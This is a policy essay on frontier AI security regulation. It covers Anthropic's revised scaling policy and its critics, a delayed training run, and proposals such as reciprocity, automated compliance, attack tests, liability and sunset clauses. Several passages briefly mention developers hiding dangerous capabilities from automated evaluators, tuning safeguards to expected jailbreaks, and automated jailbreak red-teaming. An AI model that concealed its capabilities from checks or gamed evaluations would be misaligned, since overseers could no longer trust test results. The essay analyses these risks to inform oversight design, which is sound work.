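Williams and Freund worry that the new policy weakens Anthropic's commitments on future security. Defences strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights now appear only among the recommendations. Anthropic also sets its own goals and decides whether it has met them. They suggest that the company could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap, or require its board to approve the release of very capable models.

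After closer study, they came to see the change more positively. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a commitment it won't follow.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is a harsher critic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the company broke promises that people had relied on, and points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them. In a companion post, he finds almost no meaningful commitments left on decisions about releasing models. He also worries that a company that never has to stop will do less to prepare.

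Karnofsky replies that people acted mainly because everyone knew that managers supported a public goal and that missing it would be embarrassing. The threat of a pause, he says, was never the main reason. He thinks it is unclear whether non-binding goals will work as well.

### How Anthropic changed its goals

The roadmap's list of updates offers some early evidence. Anthropic (2026) records that in May it moved resources away from building a small prototype of a research environment under extreme security, and postponed the project's first deadline from 15 May to 30 September. The company put them into "Leveling up across the board", a long list of ordinary security improvements, because it expected these to bring larger benefits sooner. Karnofsky had feared that the company had neglected this kind of work.

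A law with a fixed deadline in May might have forced Anthropic to do the less useful project first. The episode also supports the critics' assumption that specialists are scarce, since Anthropic is among the best-funded AI companies and still did not pursue both security projects at the original pace. It could presumably have moved people from other teams, as it later did, so some of the scarcity reflected its priorities.

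Anthropic also stopped routinely running a review that had found nothing its existing checks had missed. The review compared a sample of training data with the constitution for its Claude models, a document describing how they should behave. If a law had required the review, staff might have kept doing it for years, just as office workers kept changing their passwords on a schedule. But a check that usually finds nothing can still be worth keeping if the problem it looks for is serious enough.

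The same freedom lets Anthropic judge its own progress generously. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the postponed project was supposed to include physical security controls. The company did not focus on these, "in favor of other work", but judged that it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal. This may have been sensible, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

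Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system to search for jailbreaks and compared it with outsiders who had competed for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days, while the human contests ran for weeks or months. Anthropic ran the test itself, but the result suggests that AI tools could ease the shortage of specialists that the displacement argument depends on. Similar tools might also reduce the time staff spend on compliance documents.

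### A separate document for the law

Anthropic meets its legal duties to publish a safety framework in California, New York and the EU partly through its Frontier Compliance Framework. A document separate from the company's voluntary policy is useful because the laws differ from that policy in several ways.

Enforcement is probably the most important reason for Anthropic to keep its roadmap goals out of the framework that California requires it to follow. If the goals were in the framework, the company might face a penalty for missing one, and its lawyers would have good reason to ask for easier goals. Keeping the documents separate lets the company announce a target that it may not reach.

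The documents also cover different risks. Version 3 of the voluntary policy leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and no longer mentions cyber operations, all of which the EU chapter requires signatories to assess. Anthropic also revises the policy often, going from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. Keeping the compliance text in a separate legal document means Anthropic doesn't have to review it with each revision.

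But staff then have to keep two descriptions of the same safeguards consistent, a mild form of the duplication that banks complain about. The extra work may be small, because Williams and Freund find that the information in Anthropic's risk reports broadly matches what California and the EU expect companies to report. They did not measure how many hours the legal versions take.

It is harder to credit the laws with new safeguards at Anthropic, as the dates show:

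| Date | At Anthropic | In law |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First version of the policy | |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards activated | |
| August 2025 | | EU duties begin to apply |
| January 2026 | | California's law in force |
| February 2026 | Version 3 drops the promise to pause | |
| August 2026 | | EU can enforce its rules |
| November 2026 | Training run delayed | |

Anthropic introduced its classifiers and limits on outgoing data before the laws took effect, and it attributes its stronger safeguards to its own policy. It may have acted partly because it expected regulation, but frameworks like Anthropic's also shaped the laws. Karnofsky has observed in policy discussions that it is much easier for regulation to require what companies already do.

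The laws could have a larger effect on security at a developer with a weak framework or none, and compliance could take more time there. Even then, any improvement in security may have causes other than the law. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies also introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons.

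The laws limit how far a developer can retreat from its safety commitments. Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause just by publishing a new policy, but it can't stop publishing a safety framework without breaking California's law.

### The delayed training run

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the training of its next model, although no law required it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral actions" that follow the principles he wants legislators to adopt. Training was due to start in January, at least six weeks late. The delay was mainly meant to give staff time to protect the model weights better and to improve alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

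In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no security incident prompted the decision to pause pretraining. He calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had also already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run the models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were due to follow from the teams that build the models.

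These transfers matter for the displacement argument because Anthropic drew the additional staff from engineers who had been making its models more capable. These engineers may need months to learn the new work, and few of them will be experts in network security. But if a company can move staff like this, it can also replace hours lost to compliance, although its products will then improve more slowly. Supporters of regulation could add that Anthropic could have moved these engineers earlier but chose to use them for something else.

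Amodei wrote that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than the company had at the time. This suggests that voluntary effort can grow with the risk, but also that it had fallen behind.

Anthropic was under considerable pressure, though not from a legal requirement. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on AI systems that build more capable successors. The delay therefore can't show what a company would do without such pressure.

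The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which counts against the idea that shareholders always punish a company for slowing down. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and over the weekend there had been rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. We can't tell from one morning's price change how much of the rise was due to the announcement.

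It is also unclear how much the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished the first stage of training some new models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out because they can't see the original schedule. The staff transfers are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, but those numbers also come from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the standard Anthropic is aiming for far too low.

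The delay came nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Karnofsky had written that he didn't expect any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Anthropic did slow down by six weeks without a binding promise, but he thought defences against state-backed hackers might take years. The episode is evidence that a company will voluntarily accept a moderate delay, but it provides little evidence about whether one would accept a long delay.

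Amodei doesn't think voluntary effort is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities as well as invest in preventing harm, so that prevention has time to keep up. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he now wants mandatory testing and a power to block training or deployment when security hasn't kept pace with a model's capabilities.

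He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The shorter trial is consistent with the earlier example of two developers each reluctant to wait alone.

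## Policy designs meant to prevent displacement

The testing and blocking powers that Amodei wants would add to developers' compliance work. Regulators and researchers have proposed six ways to keep this work from taking effort away from security. Each addresses a different cause of displacement, and several have been tried in other industries.

### Less duplicated proof

Duplication is the easiest cause of displacement to address, because a second version of the same report adds no protection. Governments can harmonise their rules so that definitions and deadlines match. They can agree on reciprocity, where one regulator accepts another's assessment as proof. Or they can set up a single entry point that passes one incident report to every regulator entitled to it.

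Suppose a report on a break-in takes a security team 20 hours and four regulators each want one. If the team can reuse only 30% of that work for each of the others, the share the American banks reported for their examination documents, the other three reports take 14 hours each and the total is 62 hours. Under reciprocity, all four regulators would accept the first report, saving the team 42 hours while it is still dealing with the break-in.

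The United States has made slow progress. A 2022 law required the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to write one incident-reporting rule for critical infrastructure. A company may skip the report if it has already given substantially similar information to another agency that has an agreement with CISA. Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, one electricity company expected to file 65,000 reports, so an attempt to consolidate reporting can increase the number of reports. A Senate bill that year would have created a committee to harmonise cyber rules, but it did not become law.

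The government's 2026 cyber strategy promises "common sense" regulation. Officials were still considering how to carry this out, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Who Sets the Rules?*. The institute wants governments to recognise each other's product-security assessments, and calls reducing the burden without weakening security a "rare win-win". *Defragmenting International Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) also examines mutual recognition, using the EU and the United States as its case study, but warns that rules are becoming more fragmented within and between countries.

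Europe's problem comes from a decade of new laws that now overlap. *Digital autofocus* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) lists the GDPR, the AI Act, NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and DORA, a law on digital resilience in finance, among them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a simplification package, the digital omnibus, that includes a single entry point for incident reports, run by ENISA. The entry point would help AI developers only if it also passed their reports to the AI Office.

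A separate part of the package changes the AI Act. Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on the changes on 7 May 2026, according to Libertaria's *The Regulators Close* (2026), a blog post that calls the deal a surrender. The Commission still gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August, so frontier developers remained subject to their main duties.

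A shared form doesn't settle which incidents developers must report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the Act defines a serious incident for AI systems, not for the models inside them. The Commission's guidelines extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its physical infrastructure, but neither the guidelines nor the Code of Practice is binding. A developer unsure whether it must report a theft would still be unsure if there were a single portal. The portal would also hold descriptions of many companies' unrepaired weaknesses, which would make it worth attacking.

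The bluntest way to end duplication is preemption, where a national law overrides state laws. A bipartisan draft in Congress would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter urging senators not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Replacing state laws with a weak national one would save companies time but reduce the public's protection.

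Reciprocity avoids that trade-off because each government keeps its own standard but doesn't make developers prove the same thing again. California's SB 53 already lets the state designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to its own, and developers can then follow the federal rule instead. Congress has not yet passed an AI law that California could designate.

### Cheaper proof

If AI systems can do compliance work, specialists will spend less time on it even if the rules don't change. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future systems to run safety evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. The two lawyers say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but that both sides could use automation.

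According to one estimate, the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. In a company of 2,000 equally paid employees, that is the work of about 27 people. The burden is small if spread across the company, but serious if most of it falls on a security team of 60. Automating these tasks would therefore help most where it saved the time of the scarcest staff.

In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, Pearl and Jason Healey (2026) apply the idea to cybersecurity. They describe a "harmonization tax", the cost of compliance tasks that do little to improve security. They expect AI to remove much of this cost, especially where rules are duplicative or burdensome, and mostly without the most advanced models. They therefore argue that harmonising the rules has "never been less important", though they still favour it. Their argument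 seems right where rules require multiple versions of the same report, but a drafting tool cannot satisfy two rules that contradict each other.

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* includes a sample clause for a law on exporting the weights of models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could:

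- tell whether a model is covered, wrongly flagging no more than 1% of harmless models and missing no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- do so for $10,000 or less per evaluation, on fair terms for every company;
- summarise its analysis clearly enough for a person to review.

The figures are placeholders, but they show what the error rates would mean. Suppose 500 models are expensive enough to need a check and five of them are dangerous. The system would flag about five dangerous models and five harmless ones, so about half of its alarms would be false. If its errors were independent, it would have roughly a 5% chance of missing at least one dangerous model. All 500 checks would cost at most $5 million.

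The errors may not be independent. If every developer uses the same approved system, a method of hiding a capability from it works for all of them, and the system could miss all five. A 1% error rate measured on ordinary models is also weak evidence of how the system would perform on a model whose developer wants it to pass. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny legal protection to companies that mislead the system, but this requires a regulator to detect the deception.

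An unreliable checker still provides some of the benefit. Suppose a report used to take an engineer 20 hours and now takes six, all spent checking an AI draft. If one report in ten contains an error that takes 30 hours to sort out with the regulator, the average report takes nine hours, and the engineer still saves 11. Such a system is useful for drafting, but a regulator shouldn't accept its assessment in place of an inspection. To find out how far to trust it, the regulator could include models already known to be dangerous among those it checks and count how many it flags.

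O'Keefe and Frazier would let the use of an approved system count in a company's favour. The reward might be fewer inspections, a presumption of compliance that the regulator could rebut, or conclusive proof of reasonable care in a lawsuit. Conclusive proof is the riskiest option, since a company would have no legal reason to fix a weakness that the system overlooked.

Some compliance costs will remain however good the tools become. An AI agent can't guard the doors of a data centre, and some red-teaming needs people. If a law makes developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, no software can shorten the wait. The law professor Paul Ohm expects compliance costs to fall close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of them to remain.

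A team that lets an AI system write its safety reports may also miss problems it would have found by writing them itself. Karnofsky found that writing Anthropic's report on its safeguards exposed the biggest weaknesses. If reports become easier to produce, regulators might be tempted to ask for more of them. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators automate some of their own work too, but documents exchanged between two AI systems protect a model only if someone acts on what they contain.

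A trigger also starts the law too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the compliance tools, as its inventors acknowledge. The sample clause lets one official, the Secretary, decide whether the tools are adequate, and a Secretary who disliked the law could keep it from taking effect by repeatedly finding them inadequate.

### Results instead of documents

Making compliance easier to prove does little good if companies have to prove the wrong thing. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, and David Lazer distinguished in 2003 between rules that prescribe a method, a result or a planning process. For model weights, a method rule would require encryption. A result rule would require that a defined group of attackers fail to steal the weights, and let the company choose how to stop them. A planning rule would require the company to write and follow its own plan for protecting the weights.

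Under performance-based rules, the regulator measures protection itself, so companies have less reason to favour whatever an inspector can tick off. Engineers can also drop a control that has stopped working. But these rules only work if the regulator can measure the result. Coglianese and Lazer argued that planning rules suit industries where results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one method to fit all. Coglianese and Colton Crum have since made the same argument for AI.

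California's and New York's laws are mainly planning rules. The best evidence on such rules comes from pollution regulation. Lori Bennear compared factories in American states that required plans for reducing toxic chemicals with factories in other states. Releases fell more in the states that required plans, although most of them did not require factories to carry the plans out. The effect lasted about six years. A planning duty can change what companies do, but its effect may fade once they have made the easy improvements.

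Companies can game the tests that performance-based rules rely on. Volkswagen installed software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust only while the test was running. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. An AI developer could similarly tune its safeguards to the jailbreaks it expects evaluators to try. New Zealand's building code of the early 1990s required results such as keeping water out, but inspectors approved new kinds of wall that turned out to leak years later. A regulator that waited for proof that model weights were unsafe would also learn too late.

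Attack tests offer an earlier measure. Under DORA, supervisors select important financial companies, which must undergo a test on their live systems at least every three years. The method comes from a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, called TIBER-EU:

1. Specialists study which criminals or states might attack the company, and how.
2. A red team uses those methods against the live systems for several weeks. Only a few people at the company know about the test.
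3. Attackers and defenders go through the attack together.
4. The company draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses.
5. The supervisor confirms that the test met the standard, and supervisors in other EU countries accept the result.

In the last step, countries recognize each other's tests, so a bank with branches in six countries doesn't need six tests. The bank's defenders don't know about the simulated attack, so they can't prepare for it as they would for an audit.

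Britain has run similar tests on its financial companies since 2014. In its summaries, the Bank of England keeps reporting basic faults, such as weak passwords and badly configured systems. The tests evidently find real weaknesses, but the same ones persist across the industry. There is no comparison group, so nobody can say how much worse security would be without the tests.

A three-year interval is far too long for AI. A few failed attacks are also weak evidence that a model is secure. If a red team makes ten independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 failed attempts, that upper bound drops to about 3%. Skilled testers are scarce, so human teams can't make 100 serious attempts on every model. Automated red-teaming could supply some of the missing attempts, at least for jailbreaks.

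### Duties on both the provider and the downstream firm

Attack tests at a frontier developer won't reveal that a bank has given its AI assistant access to too many accounts. Regulating both companies is meant to stop either from doing less security work because it expects the other to do more. In the game described by Laufer and colleagues, suitable minimum requirements for each company can make the product safer and both companies better off.

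Cloud companies and their customers have long divided the work this way. The company protects the data centres and the underlying software, and the customer controls who can reach its data. In 2019, an intruder got through a badly configured firewall and took data on more than 100 million people that the bank Capital One kept on Amazon's servers. The bank was responsible for the configuration, and its regulator later fined it $80 million. The clear division of duties made it easier to decide who was at fault, but it didn't prevent the breach.

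DORA puts duties on both technology suppliers and the banks that use them. European authorities oversee the most important suppliers to the financial sector, while the banks remain responsible for their own risks. The AI Act does this only in part. Providers must give downstream firms information on a model's abilities and limits. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting a model to customers' accounts uses almost none, so a bank that does this would generally not take on those duties, even if the connection is dangerous.

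A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill would leave the companies to work out between them who does what. They may do this well if they can bargain, but a small firm that buys at the list price can't make a provider explain what it has tested.

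Duplication returns when the law divides duties badly between the model provider and the downstream firm. If both must run the same tests for prompt injection, one set may be wasted, while a weakness that appears only when the model is connected to a bank's email goes unexamined. It would be better for the provider to publish what it tested and under what conditions, and for the downstream firm to test the connections it has added. Small firms would still need help with the cost.

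### Money, safe harbours and liability

**Subsidies.** Public money directly eases the constraint of a fixed budget. The US government, for example, set aside $1 billion over four years for cybersecurity in state and local governments, which often can't raise money for a new duty. For AI, O'Keefe and Frazier suggest paying for the computing power needed to build compliance tools, or promising in advance to buy tools that work.

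A subsidy can crowd out private money. Suppose a developer would spend $3 million on security research without help. The government offers to pay half of the cost, and the developer raises the total to $4 million. The public then pays $2 million for $1 million of extra research, and the developer saves $1 million. Less is wasted when the subsidy goes to organisations that would otherwise have done no security research. The supply of experts is also limited in the short run, so a subsidy may only raise their salaries.

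**Safe harbours.** A safe harbour tells a company what it must do to gain legal protection, which reduces the fear that drives defensive paperwork. Ohio's 2018 law gives a company a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one published by NIST. The programme must suit the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. When the framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version. Several other states have passed similar laws.

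Ohio's safe harbour requires a company to follow its security programme as well as write it, which is stricter than rewarding the use of a single tool such as encryption. The hospital study of encryption shows the danger of the narrower approach, since publicised data losses rose after encrypted data was exempted from breach notices. A safe harbour also helps only companies that fear being sued, so a developer that expects no lawsuit over stolen model weights gains nothing from it.

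**Liability** makes companies pay for the harm they cause without giving them a checklist to follow. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators who support liability for the makers and users of advanced models argue that it would give them more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Others in the Senate want less liability in telecommunications security. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* opposes a bill that would limit both lawsuits and state enforcement at a time when AI is uncovering software flaws unusually fast.

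Liability can displace security work too. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to break-ins and found that lawyers often run the investigation so that its findings stay confidential in court. Some lawyers tell investigators not to write a report, or they keep the recommendations from the staff who need them. This legal work takes up attention during an emergency and makes the next break-in harder to prevent, even though no regulator demanded it.

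Insurers can turn the risk of a lawsuit into practical security requirements. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many began to require multi-factor authentication before selling a policy. This was in effect a private rule prescribing a specific security method, which insurers introduced quickly and backed with pricing. But they had thousands of claims to learn from, and they have almost none for stolen frontier models.

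**A required share of research.** In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A fixed share would keep capabilities work from displacing this research. A developer with a $900 million research budget that spends $90 million of it on safety would have to spend another $210 million on safety.

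India set a similar minimum in 2013, when it passed a law for large companies to spend 2% of their profits on social causes. Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna found that companies spending less than 2% raised their spending, while large companies spending more than 2% cut theirs, treating the minimum as a target. A one-third rule might likewise lead a developer that would otherwise have spent half to spend less, though no such developer is known.

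The more immediate problem is deciding which work counts toward the one-third target. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so a developer could meet much of the target by relabelling work it already does. Patching servers and vetting staff aren't research, so a company could also meet the target by moving engineers from daily security into research, in which case the rule would itself displace security work.

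### Requirements that expire

Most of the failures in the history of security rules involved requirements that stayed in force after the reasons for them no longer applied, such as password expiry and the federal studies required every three years. Scheduled review addresses this by making someone justify a requirement again. A weak version only obliges an official to write a report, while a stronger one, called a sunset clause, ends the requirement unless legislators renew it.

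The payment card industry replaces its security standard every few years. It lets companies use either the old or the new version for a time, then retires the old one. When version 4 arrived in 2022, companies had two years to switch and three years to meet many of the new requirements. This approach updates the standard without forcing companies to rebuild their controls immediately, but AI developers release several generations of models in three years.

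California's SB 53 requires a weaker form of review. From 2027, a state department must assess every year whether the law's definitions, including the definition of a frontier model, still fit the technology. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature may ignore. New thresholds could extend the law to a dangerous model that needed little computing power to train, but the annual review doesn't cover whether each reporting duty is worth the time it takes.

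Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, propose a more thorough replacement. They compare technology law to software that has been patched hastily for years, so that each new feature is harder to add than the last. They argue that Congress relies on laws written for other purposes and industries, and should rework them under a new expert agency. With fewer overlapping laws, companies would spend less effort proving the same things more than once. But if the agency is created before the old duties are removed, companies would have to report to one more office.

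A sunset clause can also remove a rule that works. A 2015 law protects American companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It expired on 30 September 2025, as Congress failed to agree on a budget, although nobody had decided that it was harmful. Congress revived it about six weeks later. For basic protections, a safer design would keep the old requirement in force until the regulator confirms or replaces it, and let only the reporting duties expire by default.

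Some security measures can be updated without new legislation. The State Department, for example, used continuous scoring to update its list of urgent flaws every day under a law that hadn't changed. A law can specify the result and who is responsible for it, and leave the list of controls to a document that engineers can revise.

### The American bills of late 2026

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that have appeared since then. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

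| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| What a developer must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before each release | Safety standards set by the government |
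| Most likely source of displacement | Reports with no required result | Waiting for approval of changes | Demands on the same few specialists |

The last row is an inference from the designs, since none of the bills has become law. None of them would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Keeping those laws protects the public if the federal standard is weak, but developers would answer to a federal regulator as well as those in California, New York and Brussels. Reciprocity between regulators would therefore matter more than it does now. Independent testers make reciprocity easier to arrange, because one organisation's report could go to several governments.

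The MONITOR Act's licences would give a regulator the most control over a release. They could also repeat the problem with certified encryption software, unless the law made an exception for urgent security fixes.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating results. Evaluators inside a company can try to defeat a safeguard instead of reading about it, and they can watch how staff handle an alert. But they would need time from the engineers who built the safeguard, and the government would have to recruit evaluators from the same small pool as the companies. If it hired 100 people from the companies' safety teams, oversight would improve but the companies' safety work would suffer, at least until more people were trained.

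The bill would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties, which gives them a reason to go beyond the standard. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require developers to limit how fast their capabilities grow. Of the designs considered here, only this limit addresses threats growing faster than defences. Automation can't reduce the delay it causes, since the limit is meant to slow developers down.

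Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposed AI safety legislation "a floor – not a ceiling" and promises that it will adapt as the technology changes (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. The delay would give companies time to hire, which reduces displacement, but would leave the public with little new protection in the meantime.

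Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If Congress later requires a different audit, developers will have to repeat the work unless the new regulator accepts the earlier results.

Some advocates want stricter requirements for more dangerous AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with specific safeguards for each level. It also proposes stationing independent examiners inside companies. Anthropic's old policy was similar, but its own staff were the examiners. Outside examiners would remove the pressure on employees to conclude that a threshold hadn't been reached, but AI could still reach a level whose safeguards nobody knows how to build in time.

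The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, recommends a narrower approach in *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026). It advises Congress to focus on immediate risks that recent incidents have demonstrated, and to close gaps in existing law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security. It argues that reports on the Hugging Face break-in show that long-established practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented it or limited the damage.

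The EFF returned to the subject in November, after more incidents had come to light. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, write that some of the world's largest technology companies had neglected basic precautions while testing models on systems connected to the internet. The breached websites included that of Australia's healthcare system. Because monitoring was poor, developers didn't notice most of the incidents until long afterwards.

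These findings weaken the claim that developers already do the basics and rules would only distract them. A duty to isolate and monitor dangerous tests would also need little paperwork, because an inspector can try to escape the sandbox or check whether an alarm goes off. Such a duty would push companies towards the ordinary security work that Karnofsky feared Anthropic had neglected.

The EFF's advice would delay rules until a risk has been demonstrated. That is reasonable for break-ins, which have happened repeatedly and mostly left time to repair the damage, but much less so for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first demonstration might be an epidemic. A law could follow the EFF on containment and monitoring, where engineers know what works, and require attack tests for the rarer dangers without prescribing how a developer should pass them.
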